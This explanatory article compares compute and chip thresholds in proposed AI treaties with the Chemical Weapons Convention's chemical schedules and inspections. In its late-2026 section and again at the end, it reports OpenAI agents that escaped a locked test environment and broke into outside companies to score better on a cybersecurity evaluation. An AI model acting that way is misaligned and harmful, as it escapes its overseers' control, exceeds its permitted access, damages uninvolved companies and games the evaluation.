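# Tiered limits on training compute and AI chips in proposed international AI treaties

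## What the proposed treaties would limit: training compute and AI chips

Tiered compute limits are a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence. Participating states would regulate AI training runs according to their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Small runs would be unrestricted, larger ones would need a declaration or a licence, and the largest would be illegal. Some drafts also regulate the specialised chips that perform those operations, since an inspector can find a hall full of hardware more easily than a computation.

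*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and is designed for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would not restrict smaller runs.

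### Training, post-training and inference

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, the developer starts with random parameter values and feeds in an enormous body of text, split into word fragments called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and after every batch of predictions an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the next batch slightly better. For a leading model, this first training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months.

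Post-training comes afterwards and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

Inference is the running of a trained model. A user sends a question and the model computes an answer, but its parameters no longer change. The MIRI draft depends on the distinction between training and inference, because it is meant to stop new and more capable models while letting people keep using existing ones. The same chips can do both jobs, so a busy data centre may be answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose therefore begins by establishing which of the two is happening. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction somewhat less clear, since much of its computing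 consists of the model producing attempts, which is inference used for training.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP is the total number of these operations, and FLOP/s is the number done each second. A treaty needs both units because it must measure the total computation in a training run and the speed of a chip or a building full of chips.

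Chip speed is usually measured in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a chip that the American company NVIDIA designed for AI work. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, meaning that each number takes up 16 bits of memory. The precision has to be specified because the same chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. A chip with double the H100's speed counts as two H100-equivalents. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and sixteen of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

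The total compute used in a training run depends on how many chips are used and how long they run. A single H100 at its full rated speed would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s at 40 per cent of rated speed (a plausible figure, since chips spend much of a training run waiting for data) would take 29 days. A limit on total compute therefore does not limit how many chips someone may own, and a modest cluster can reach a large total if it runs long enough. This is one reason for drafters to regulate hardware as well as training runs.

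### Estimating the training compute of a model

Nobody has to count operations one by one. For language models of the current kind a standard approximation serves:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to change each parameter takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more. The rule leaves out some smaller terms but is accurate enough to place a model in a tier, unless the model is very near a boundary.

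For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each token, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is eighteen times too high. DeepSeek later built its reasoning model R1 by post-training V3, and Scher and colleagues put R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is consistent with the V3 estimate.

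Inference needs only the first two of the six operations. A thousand-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, which an H100 running at its rated speed would complete in less than a tenth of a second. Training uses a large amount of compute in a single run, whereas inference uses a little for each answer, though a popular service generates a great many answers.

### Why drafters chose compute

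The first advantage of limiting training compute is that an authority can estimate it before a run begins. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance, so the authority can apply the formula and refuse permission. The model's capabilities become clear only after it has been trained, which is too late if the fear is that certain models are too dangerous to build at all.

Training compute also gives drafters a rough indication of how much harm a model could do. Models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a regularity researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and described the threshold as a first filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny. They also report the objection that scaling laws are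 observed patterns that aren't guaranteed to hold.

The alternatives to compute have worse practical problems. In the same review, Scholefield and colleagues cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on AI regulation, who consider a model's architecture hard to quantify and find no objective or standard way to score the quality of training data. The campaign group PauseAI includes expected capabilities in its threshold, but concedes that these are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce. Tests of finished models are not yet reliable enough either. A change in a test's wording can shift the result, and the UK's AI Security Institute has warned that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Compute is favored partly because it is the only candidate that an outsider can quantify in advance.

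*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, is an early and much-cited statement of the case for governing AI through hardware. It describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large data centres are hard to hide because they draw a great deal of power. Suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, but nobody can withhold an algorithm once it is public. Chips also come in units with known speeds. Data and finished models, by contrast, are files that anyone can copy at almost no cost.

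Sastry and colleagues added a fourth property, a concentrated supply chain. According to MIRI, NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. High-bandwidth memory, a component of the chips, is another bottleneck. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, need thousands of these chips. A treaty body that monitored a few factories could in principle track nearly every new AI chip from the production line to its destination.

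This advantage may not last, because China is trying to build its own chip industry. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks it is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though he was defending American export controls at the time. Scher and colleagues expect the bottlenecks to loosen the longer governments wait. They also think limits on compute are not enough, because better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability. Their draft therefore restricts some AI research too, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

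### The drafts and the harms they address

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide compute cap to reduce the risk of human extinction from advanced AI. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation aims to prevent loss of human control and would reserve the largest permitted training runs for a joint international laboratory. In 2024, Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. PauseAI also fears superintelligence. Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) were concerned more broadly with civilian AI whose harms cross borders. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, addresses loss of control as well as misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause a project. Scher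 and colleagues group their own proposal with 2025 proposals by Anthony Aguirre and by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, as attempts to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely. The MIRI draft itself is mainly meant to prevent extinction.

Researchers and campaigners made all of these proposals, and no government has adopted any. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for theirs does not yet exist.

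### Where governments and companies stand in late 2026

Governments have already used compute thresholds in domestic law, but to impose duties on developers rather than to cap training compute. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing "systemic risk", and an executive order by President Biden, since revoked, required developers to report training above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both thresholds are higher than those in most of the treaty drafts.

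In the summer of 2026, the idea of slowing AI development spread from campaigners to AI companies. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

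A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The passage names no threshold and calls for no immediate slowdown. It does contain the argument that every treaty draft relies on, that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

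Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. The sequel, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared in November and outlined legislation on five principles:

- risk assessment requirements;
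- testing and auditing;
- outside evaluators embedded in the companies;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors;
- pacing the frontier of AI.

Amodei does not support a treaty that would halt AI development. His essay calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, and it favours coordination with China on safety only alongside continued export controls. The MIRI draft would forbid new models more than a quarter the size of DeepSeek-R1, which amounts to a halt. Even Amodei's milder plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

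The White House prefers voluntary measures. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

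Diplomacy between the United States and China has produced agreements on AI, but no limit on training. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent said before the November round that the two sides would share testing methods and keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This cooperation resembles an early step on the path MIRI sketches towards its treaty, where secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs come before any negotiation over limits.

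Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination to keep the technology under human control. They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but this rule covers only how AI is used and leaves both countries free to train models of any size. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, AsiaOne reported. The United States is thus already using the hardware bottleneck on which the draft treaties depend, but it is doing so to keep its lead over China.

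## How the Chemical Weapons Convention grades chemicals and duties

The Chemical Weapons Convention governs an industry whose materials and plants can serve civilian purposes, such as making paint, or military ones. It came into force in 1997 and bans its 193 member states from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the members meet each year as the Conference of the States Parties and elect an Executive Council of 41 states. A permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, sends out inspectors and is led by a Director-General. Together these bodies form the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague.

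The Convention interests drafters of AI treaties because it grades chemicals by their danger and civilian use, and sets heavier duties for the higher grades.

### The three schedules

The grades take the form of three lists, called schedules. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria for each list.

Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and some chemicals one production step away from them. A chemical is a candidate for the list if a state has developed or used it as a weapon, if it closely resembles an agent already listed, if it is toxic enough to serve as a weapon, or if it is used in the last stage of making one. It should also have "little or no use" for permitted purposes. The current list, in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), includes the nerve agents sarin, soman, tabun and VX, mustard gas, and two natural poisons, ricin and saxitoxin.

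Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses but does not make in large commercial quantities. Part A lists toxic chemicals, and Part B lists precursors, the ingredients for making toxic chemicals. Regulations of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) name two chemicals from Part A: BZ, which causes delirium, and PFIB, a poisonous gas produced in the manufacture of non-stick plastics. Part B includes thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that is also a precursor of mustard gas.

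Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide are the best-known examples. Armies used both in the First World War, and both are now ingredients in many commercial products.

The wording of the criteria weakens from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. Schedule 1 chemicals pose a "high risk" to the Convention, Schedule 2 chemicals a "significant risk" and Schedule 3 chemicals "a risk". Their toxicity "would", "could" or "might", respectively, enable someone to use them as weapons. States must take the criteria into account, but they decide by judgment rather than by formula. UK government guidance for British companies (2016) describes the lists as only "roughly" based on commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare.

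### What each schedule requires

Numbers enter only after a chemical has its place on a list. The table gives the main ones, from the Convention's Verification Annex.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Unscheduled organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production limit | 1 tonne per state, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes | None | None | None |
| Declaration | All approved facilities; laboratories making under 100 g a year for research or medicine are exempt | Sites that make, process or consume more than 1 kg (BZ), 100 kg (rest of Part A) or 1 tonne (Part B) a year | Sites that make more than 30 tonnes a year | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year in all, or more than 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine at one plant |
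| Routine inspection | All declared facilities | Above 10 kg (BZ), 1 tonne (rest of Part A) or 10 tonnes (Part B) | Above 200 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Transfers abroad | To member states only, for the permitted purposes, with 30 days' notice and no re-export | To and from member states only | To non-members only with an end-use certificate | No special rule |

The one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals applies to a whole country. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a state may hold no more than a tonne of these chemicals at any time and acquire no more than a tonne in any year. It must make them at a single small facility, in vessels of at most 100 litres each and 500 litres in total, on lines that cannot run continuously. As exceptions, one other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for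 protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, and approved facilities may each make up to 10 kg a year for research or medicine. A state must send the OPCW a detailed description of any new facility 180 days before it opens.

For Schedule 2, the inspection threshold is always ten times the declaration threshold. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, activity in any of the previous three years and plans for the next one also count, so a plant that stands idle for a season is still covered. The plant gets 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which may last up to 96 hours. Inspectors can take samples, examine records and compare what they find with the declaration.

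Schedule 3 duties are lighter. Companies declare only production, so a factory that buys phosgene and uses it up has nothing to declare. *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a copy of the treaty text kept by the Federation of American Scientists, lets companies report output in broad ranges, the highest being "above 100,000 tonnes". The Secretariat picks sites at random, with some weight for geography and risk, and gives 120 hours' notice of an inspection that may last up to a day.

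Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the same amount of two chemicals can carry different duties. If a plant makes five kilograms of sarin in a year for medical research, the state must approve and declare the plant and open it to inspection. If it makes five kilograms of BZ, the production must be declared, but the plant faces no routine inspection. If it makes five kilograms of PFIB or phosgene, there is no duty to declare the plant.

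### Plants that make nothing on the lists

The last column of the table covers plants whose products appear on no schedule. They make "discrete organic chemicals", which are roughly carbon compounds that a chemist can identify individually. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. According to the British guidance, the other plants matter because they can make many different chemicals. A factory equipped to make one complicated phosphorus compound may be able to make another, and nerve agents such as sarin contain phosphorus. This is presumably why the threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

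Inspectors at these plants check the declaration and look for Schedule 1 chemicals that should not be there. They visit only a sample of sites. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, the most inspections a state has to accept each year at its Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants combined is three plus 5 per cent of the number of declared sites, up to a total of 20. A country with 100 such sites could receive eight visits a year, while one with 1,000 could receive 20, or an average of one visit per site every fifty years.

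### The general purpose criterion

The Convention defines chemical weapons in Article II, separately from the schedules that guide inspections, and the definition is much broader than those lists. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Every toxic chemical and every precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

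The same substance can therefore be legal for one purpose and illegal for another. Police may use tear gas, but an army that uses it as a method of warfare breaks the Convention, according to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*. Chlorine is on no schedule, and cities add it to drinking water. It becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to hurt people, according to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, written during the OPCW's investigation of an April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma. The Trench adds that the drafters wanted the ban to cover toxic chemicals nobody had yet invented.

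Compute thresholds alone provide no such backstop. If a developer worked out how to train a dangerous model with 10²¹ FLOP, the run would fall below both training thresholds in the MIRI draft and need no approval. The draft restricts AI research to narrow this gap. A rule about purpose would help with some of the harms drafters fear, such as a group training a small model to design pathogens. It would do little about loss of control, because a company could build a system it cannot control while pursuing ordinary commercial aims.

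### How states change the schedules

Amending the Convention itself is very hard, because a majority of all member states must vote in favour at a special conference, with none against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XV Amendments* sets out a shorter procedure for technical changes to the annexes, which applies to all changes to the schedules. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Executive Council has 90 days to recommend for or against it. If the Council is in favour and no state objects within a further 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members. If even one state objects, the next Conference decides.

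States first changed the schedules in 2019, after an attack with a Novichok nerve agent. The Soviet Union had developed the Novichoks during the Cold War, but no schedule listed them. On 4 March 2018, in the English city of Salisbury, somebody used one to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had also worked for Britain. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June killed one person.

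The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two new families of chemicals to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The Director-General finished evaluating the proposal on 14 December, and the Council recommended adoption on 14 January 2019, 90 days after the proposal. One state then objected. Russia had a rival proposal for five families, which also covered the Salisbury agent, according to CBW Events, a chronicle of chemical and biological weapons diplomacy. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia at first opposed the Western proposal and changed its position after its own was accepted. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to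 the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal. Without the objection, the same steps would have taken about a year.

Chemistry World points out that the general purpose criterion already prohibited the attack before the Novichoks were listed, just as it prohibited the use of chlorine in Syria. Listing the Novichoks gave the OPCW the right to monitor them and the acquisition of their precursors. Two of the new entries cover whole families of chemicals, so a chemical is still covered if one side chain is swapped for another of up to ten carbon atoms.

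A treaty built on compute thresholds would depend much more than the Convention on quick revision. The Convention's lists can be out of date for a year or two because its underlying ban still applies. A compute treaty may have no such ban in place when algorithmic progress makes a legal amount of compute dangerous, so the drafts need amendment rules that work faster than those in Article XV.

### What the AI proposals borrow

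Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) credits the Convention, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Bilge's proposed treaty as sources of some of its principles. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, discusses the Convention in more detail. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that could stop training runs above a threshold, and treats the Convention as one of four precedents. The others are the nuclear inspection regime, a group of states that coordinates export controls, and the American programme that sped Covid-19 vaccines into production.

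Al Ramiah and colleagues borrow two tools from the Convention: declarations, which would cover data centres, and challenge inspections, in which one member demands a surprise visit to another. They also want a registry of chips and an oversight body comparable to the OPCW. Their main argument for the analogy is that the OPCW tracks the ingredients of chemical weapons, many of which have civilian uses, before they become weapons. They think an AI treaty should likewise control compute, because that may be the most practical way to limit what models can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the same comparison and classes compute as a central input, like fissile material or chemical precursors.

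The MIRI draft includes some of the same measures. Scher and colleagues list mandatory reporting and challenge inspections among the ways to locate chips, and they would require clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in monitored facilities. Wasil and colleagues looked for lessons about institutions and found that verification had been vital to the nuclear and chemical agreements, whereas a Soviet programme that employed over 50,000 people went undetected under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. They also note that the OPCW offers its members training and support for peaceful chemistry, among other benefits, and suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications.

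None of these proposals appears to have schedules like the Convention's, which are graded lists of named items. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the schedules only as part of the OPCW's verification system. The MIRI draft sets two thresholds for training runs and one for chip clusters. Scholefield and colleagues write that earlier proposals commonly set a compute threshold and regulate whatever exceeds it. The drafters kept the Convention's structure, in which duties rise with danger and most activity stays free, but replaced its lists with a numerical scale.

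### How far the analogy holds

A schedule classifies a substance by what it is and then by how much of it there is, whereas a compute tier depends only on quantity. Two training runs of 5 × 10²³ FLOP fall into the same tier of the MIRI draft even if one produces a weather model and the other a system that writes malicious software. Compute tiers are easier to administer than schedules because states don't have to negotiate over each new model the way they did over the Novichoks.

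The Convention's rules for unscheduled plants are closer to a compute tier. They apply once a plant's total output of a huge class of harmless products passes 200 tonnes, because a large and versatile plant could be turned to other work, as could a data centre. But a plant that passes this threshold only has to be declared and may be inspected. Outside Schedule 1, the Convention never forbids a company to produce more, and it has a reporting range for plants that make over 100,000 tonnes of a chemical once used to kill soldiers. A prohibition threshold for AI would make a training run illegal because of its size alone.

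The comparison between chips and precursors is also loose. A tonne of precursor can make only so much mustard gas because it is used up in production, whereas a chip can be reused for many training runs. In this respect, chips are more like the reaction vessels at a Schedule 1 facility, whose volume the Convention limits to 500 litres. A cap on the size of chip clusters also limits the capacity of equipment.

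More seriously, AI has no equivalent of sarin. The limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are politically tolerable because these chemicals have almost no civilian use, so states gave up very little when they agreed to keep less than a tonne. No AI chip is useful only for weapons. The drafts would prohibit the largest training runs, which produce the models that companies most want to sell, so their strictest limits, unlike the Convention's, would cause the greatest commercial loss. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing beneficial AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

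Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, a group connected with Uppsala University, raised a similar objection in June 2026 in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* They observe that sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An inspector would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of checking whether a substance is present. The choice of sarin favours their argument, because the OPCW also manages dual-use chemicals such as phosgene and thiodiglycol. It can do so partly because inspectors at those plants can take a sample and test it for Schedule 1 chemicals. Compute thresholds are meant to give AI inspectors a similarly simple check, whether a training run exceeded a given number of operations. The objection therefore applies more strongly to treaties that regulate capabilities directly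 than to tiered compute limits, provided that the number of operations tracks the danger reasonably well.

Their second objection concerns staffing. Inspectors at the OPCW and its nuclear counterpart, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses expertise because it limits its inspectors to seven years' service. Counting chips requires less specialised expertise than judging models, so staffing might be less of a problem for a compute treaty, although someone would still have to tell training from inference on a working cluster.

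The third objection is that AI changes faster than chemical weapons do. Inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work for chemical weapons because the weapons have hardly changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI changes on a cycle of six to 24 months. The Novichok amendment took nearly 20 months, even though it concerned agents that were already decades old.

Nuclear arms control may be the better model for some purposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts the chemical schedules among the useful structural lessons but warns that every such analogy has significant limits. It considers IAEA practices the closest match for an AI treaty, and compares a chip registry to the accounts inspectors keep of nuclear material. Like compute tiers, those accounts mainly track quantity.

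### Who would inspect

The Uppsala paper also examines who carried out inspections, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Under one such treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals.

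Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, modelled on the OPCW. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, since institutional inspectors account for slightly under half of the cases in the larger treaties. The MIRI draft would mix the two approaches, with a technical body to coordinate verification and support for independent checks by the United States and China. This seems sensible because the two powers do not trust each other.

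Ten provisions in the database forbid a state to interfere with another's satellites and similar means of remote surveillance, and seven forbid concealment. All 17 are in two-party treaties. The paper favors protecting this kind of monitoring in an AI treaty with many members, but reports finding no precedent for doing so.

Challenge inspections are the part of the Convention that drafters of AI treaties borrow most readily. Wasil and colleagues explain that an inspection can begin within 12 hours of notice, the accused state cannot refuse it, and stopping it takes a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council. Yet no challenge inspection had taken place by 2021, according to a source cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The Uppsala researchers think that states hold back from requesting one when a great power backs the suspected state.

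Syria shows the limits of such protection. It joined the Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended its rights in April 2021, but Wasil and colleagues report that Russian vetoes at the UN Security Council helped leave the matter largely unresolved. This problem would be central to an AI treaty, because the states most able to break it are the United States and China, which are also the first two members of the governing council in the MIRI draft.

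Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose triggering challenge inspections automatically, so that no state has to accuse another to request one. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and an unexplained anomaly would prompt an inspection. The researchers have yet to work out how sensitive the trigger should be. A government that would block an accusation might also refuse to supply the data.

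## The training compute tiers in each draft

Most of the drafts set two thresholds for training compute. Developers must register or get approval for any training run above the lower one, the oversight threshold. Runs above the higher one, the prohibition threshold, are illegal. The oversight thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP across the drafts and the prohibition thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, so the most lenient ban starts at a thousand times as much compute as the strictest.

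### Bans that start at 10²⁴ FLOP

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil set a Danger Threshold at 10²¹ FLOP and a Moratorium Threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP. Between the two, states must make developers show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. Above the Moratorium Threshold, states must forbid anyone, civilian or military, to develop, deploy, transfer, possess or use a model. These are minimum standards, and states may also regulate smaller runs.

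As written, the ban on possession covers models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Developers have released the parameters of many of these models for anyone to download, and Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using them. The MIRI draft therefore bans new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, its Strict Threshold, but lets people keep using existing models.

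The lower boundary in the MIRI draft, the Monitored Threshold, is 10²² FLOP, ten times Miotti and Wasil's Danger Threshold. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need more study. The two main thresholds are the same in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* and in the version of *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

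A cap below what an industry can already do has precedents in arms control. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and forced the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships. Miotti and Wasil's treaty is closer to this precedent than the MIRI draft is, because its ban on possessing the largest models would amount to scrapping them. The MIRI draft would let developers keep their existing models but stop them from training more of the largest ones.

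The cap in the MIRI draft also has exceptions. The Coalition Technical Body, which would run the agreement from day to day, may authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its Director-General considers safe. It may also presume approval for runs for these purposes between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

The versions of the draft differ on who controls exceptions to the cap. In the version by Scher and colleagues, an exception stands unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes it. The text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies requires the Council to approve an exception first by a two-thirds vote. While the United States and China are the only members, the result is much the same, because each can block an exception. If the Council grew to six members, the two-thirds rule would let four of them approve a run above the cap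 over American or Chinese objections.

Both drafts also contain a ban that does not depend on compute. Miotti and Wasil would prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence at any scale. The MIRI draft forbids states to develop superintelligence "by any means" and defines it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. These bans resemble the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but nobody could safely confirm that a model meets MIRI's definition. Scher and colleagues address this by having the treaty presume that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so intent does not have to be proved separately.

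### Bans that start at 10²⁷ FLOP

*A Narrow Path* is far more permissive about training compute. Its April 2025 edition requires a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibits runs above 10²⁷, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That paper compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found numerical thresholds in only four.

Miotti co-wrote both *A Narrow Path* and the 2023 treaty. In less than two years, the threshold for his proposed ban rose by a factor of a thousand, and the oversight threshold rose by a factor of ten thousand. The later plan relies less on limits on total compute. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it also limits the speed of computing clusters and requires a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, however little compute they take. The 2023 treaty has no limit on cluster speed. Even so, a developer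 could lawfully train much larger models under the later plan.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre chose the same cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published in 2025. Below the cap, Aguirre grades models mainly by what they can do. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* define three traits:

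- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight, or someone could easily adapt it to do so.
- **Generality:** it has a wide range of uses, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and can learn new ones.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

The number of strong traits a model has determines its risk tier, from RT-0 to RT-3. A model with none is in RT-0, and its developer has no duties. A model with one is in RT-1, and its developer may train it freely but may have to present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough, before releasing it. A model with two is in RT-2, and its developer must register the training with a national authority and submit to independent audits before release.

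A model with all three traits is in RT-3. Aguirre treats this combination as artificial general intelligence (AGI). A developer may train such a model only after a national authority has approved a safety and security plan, and may release it only with a stronger safety case and a kill switch that nobody can remove. RT-4 prohibits models that exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in training or a set speed when running.

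Aguirre's examples show how this scheme's tiers differ from tiers based on compute. OpenAI's GPT-4 is strong only in generality, AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) only in intelligence, and a self-driving car only in autonomy, so all three would be in RT-1. MuZero, a program that learns to play many games, is strong in both generality and intelligence and would be in at least RT-2. The OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment were clearly autonomous, and an authority that also judged them strong in generality and intelligence would put them in RT-3.

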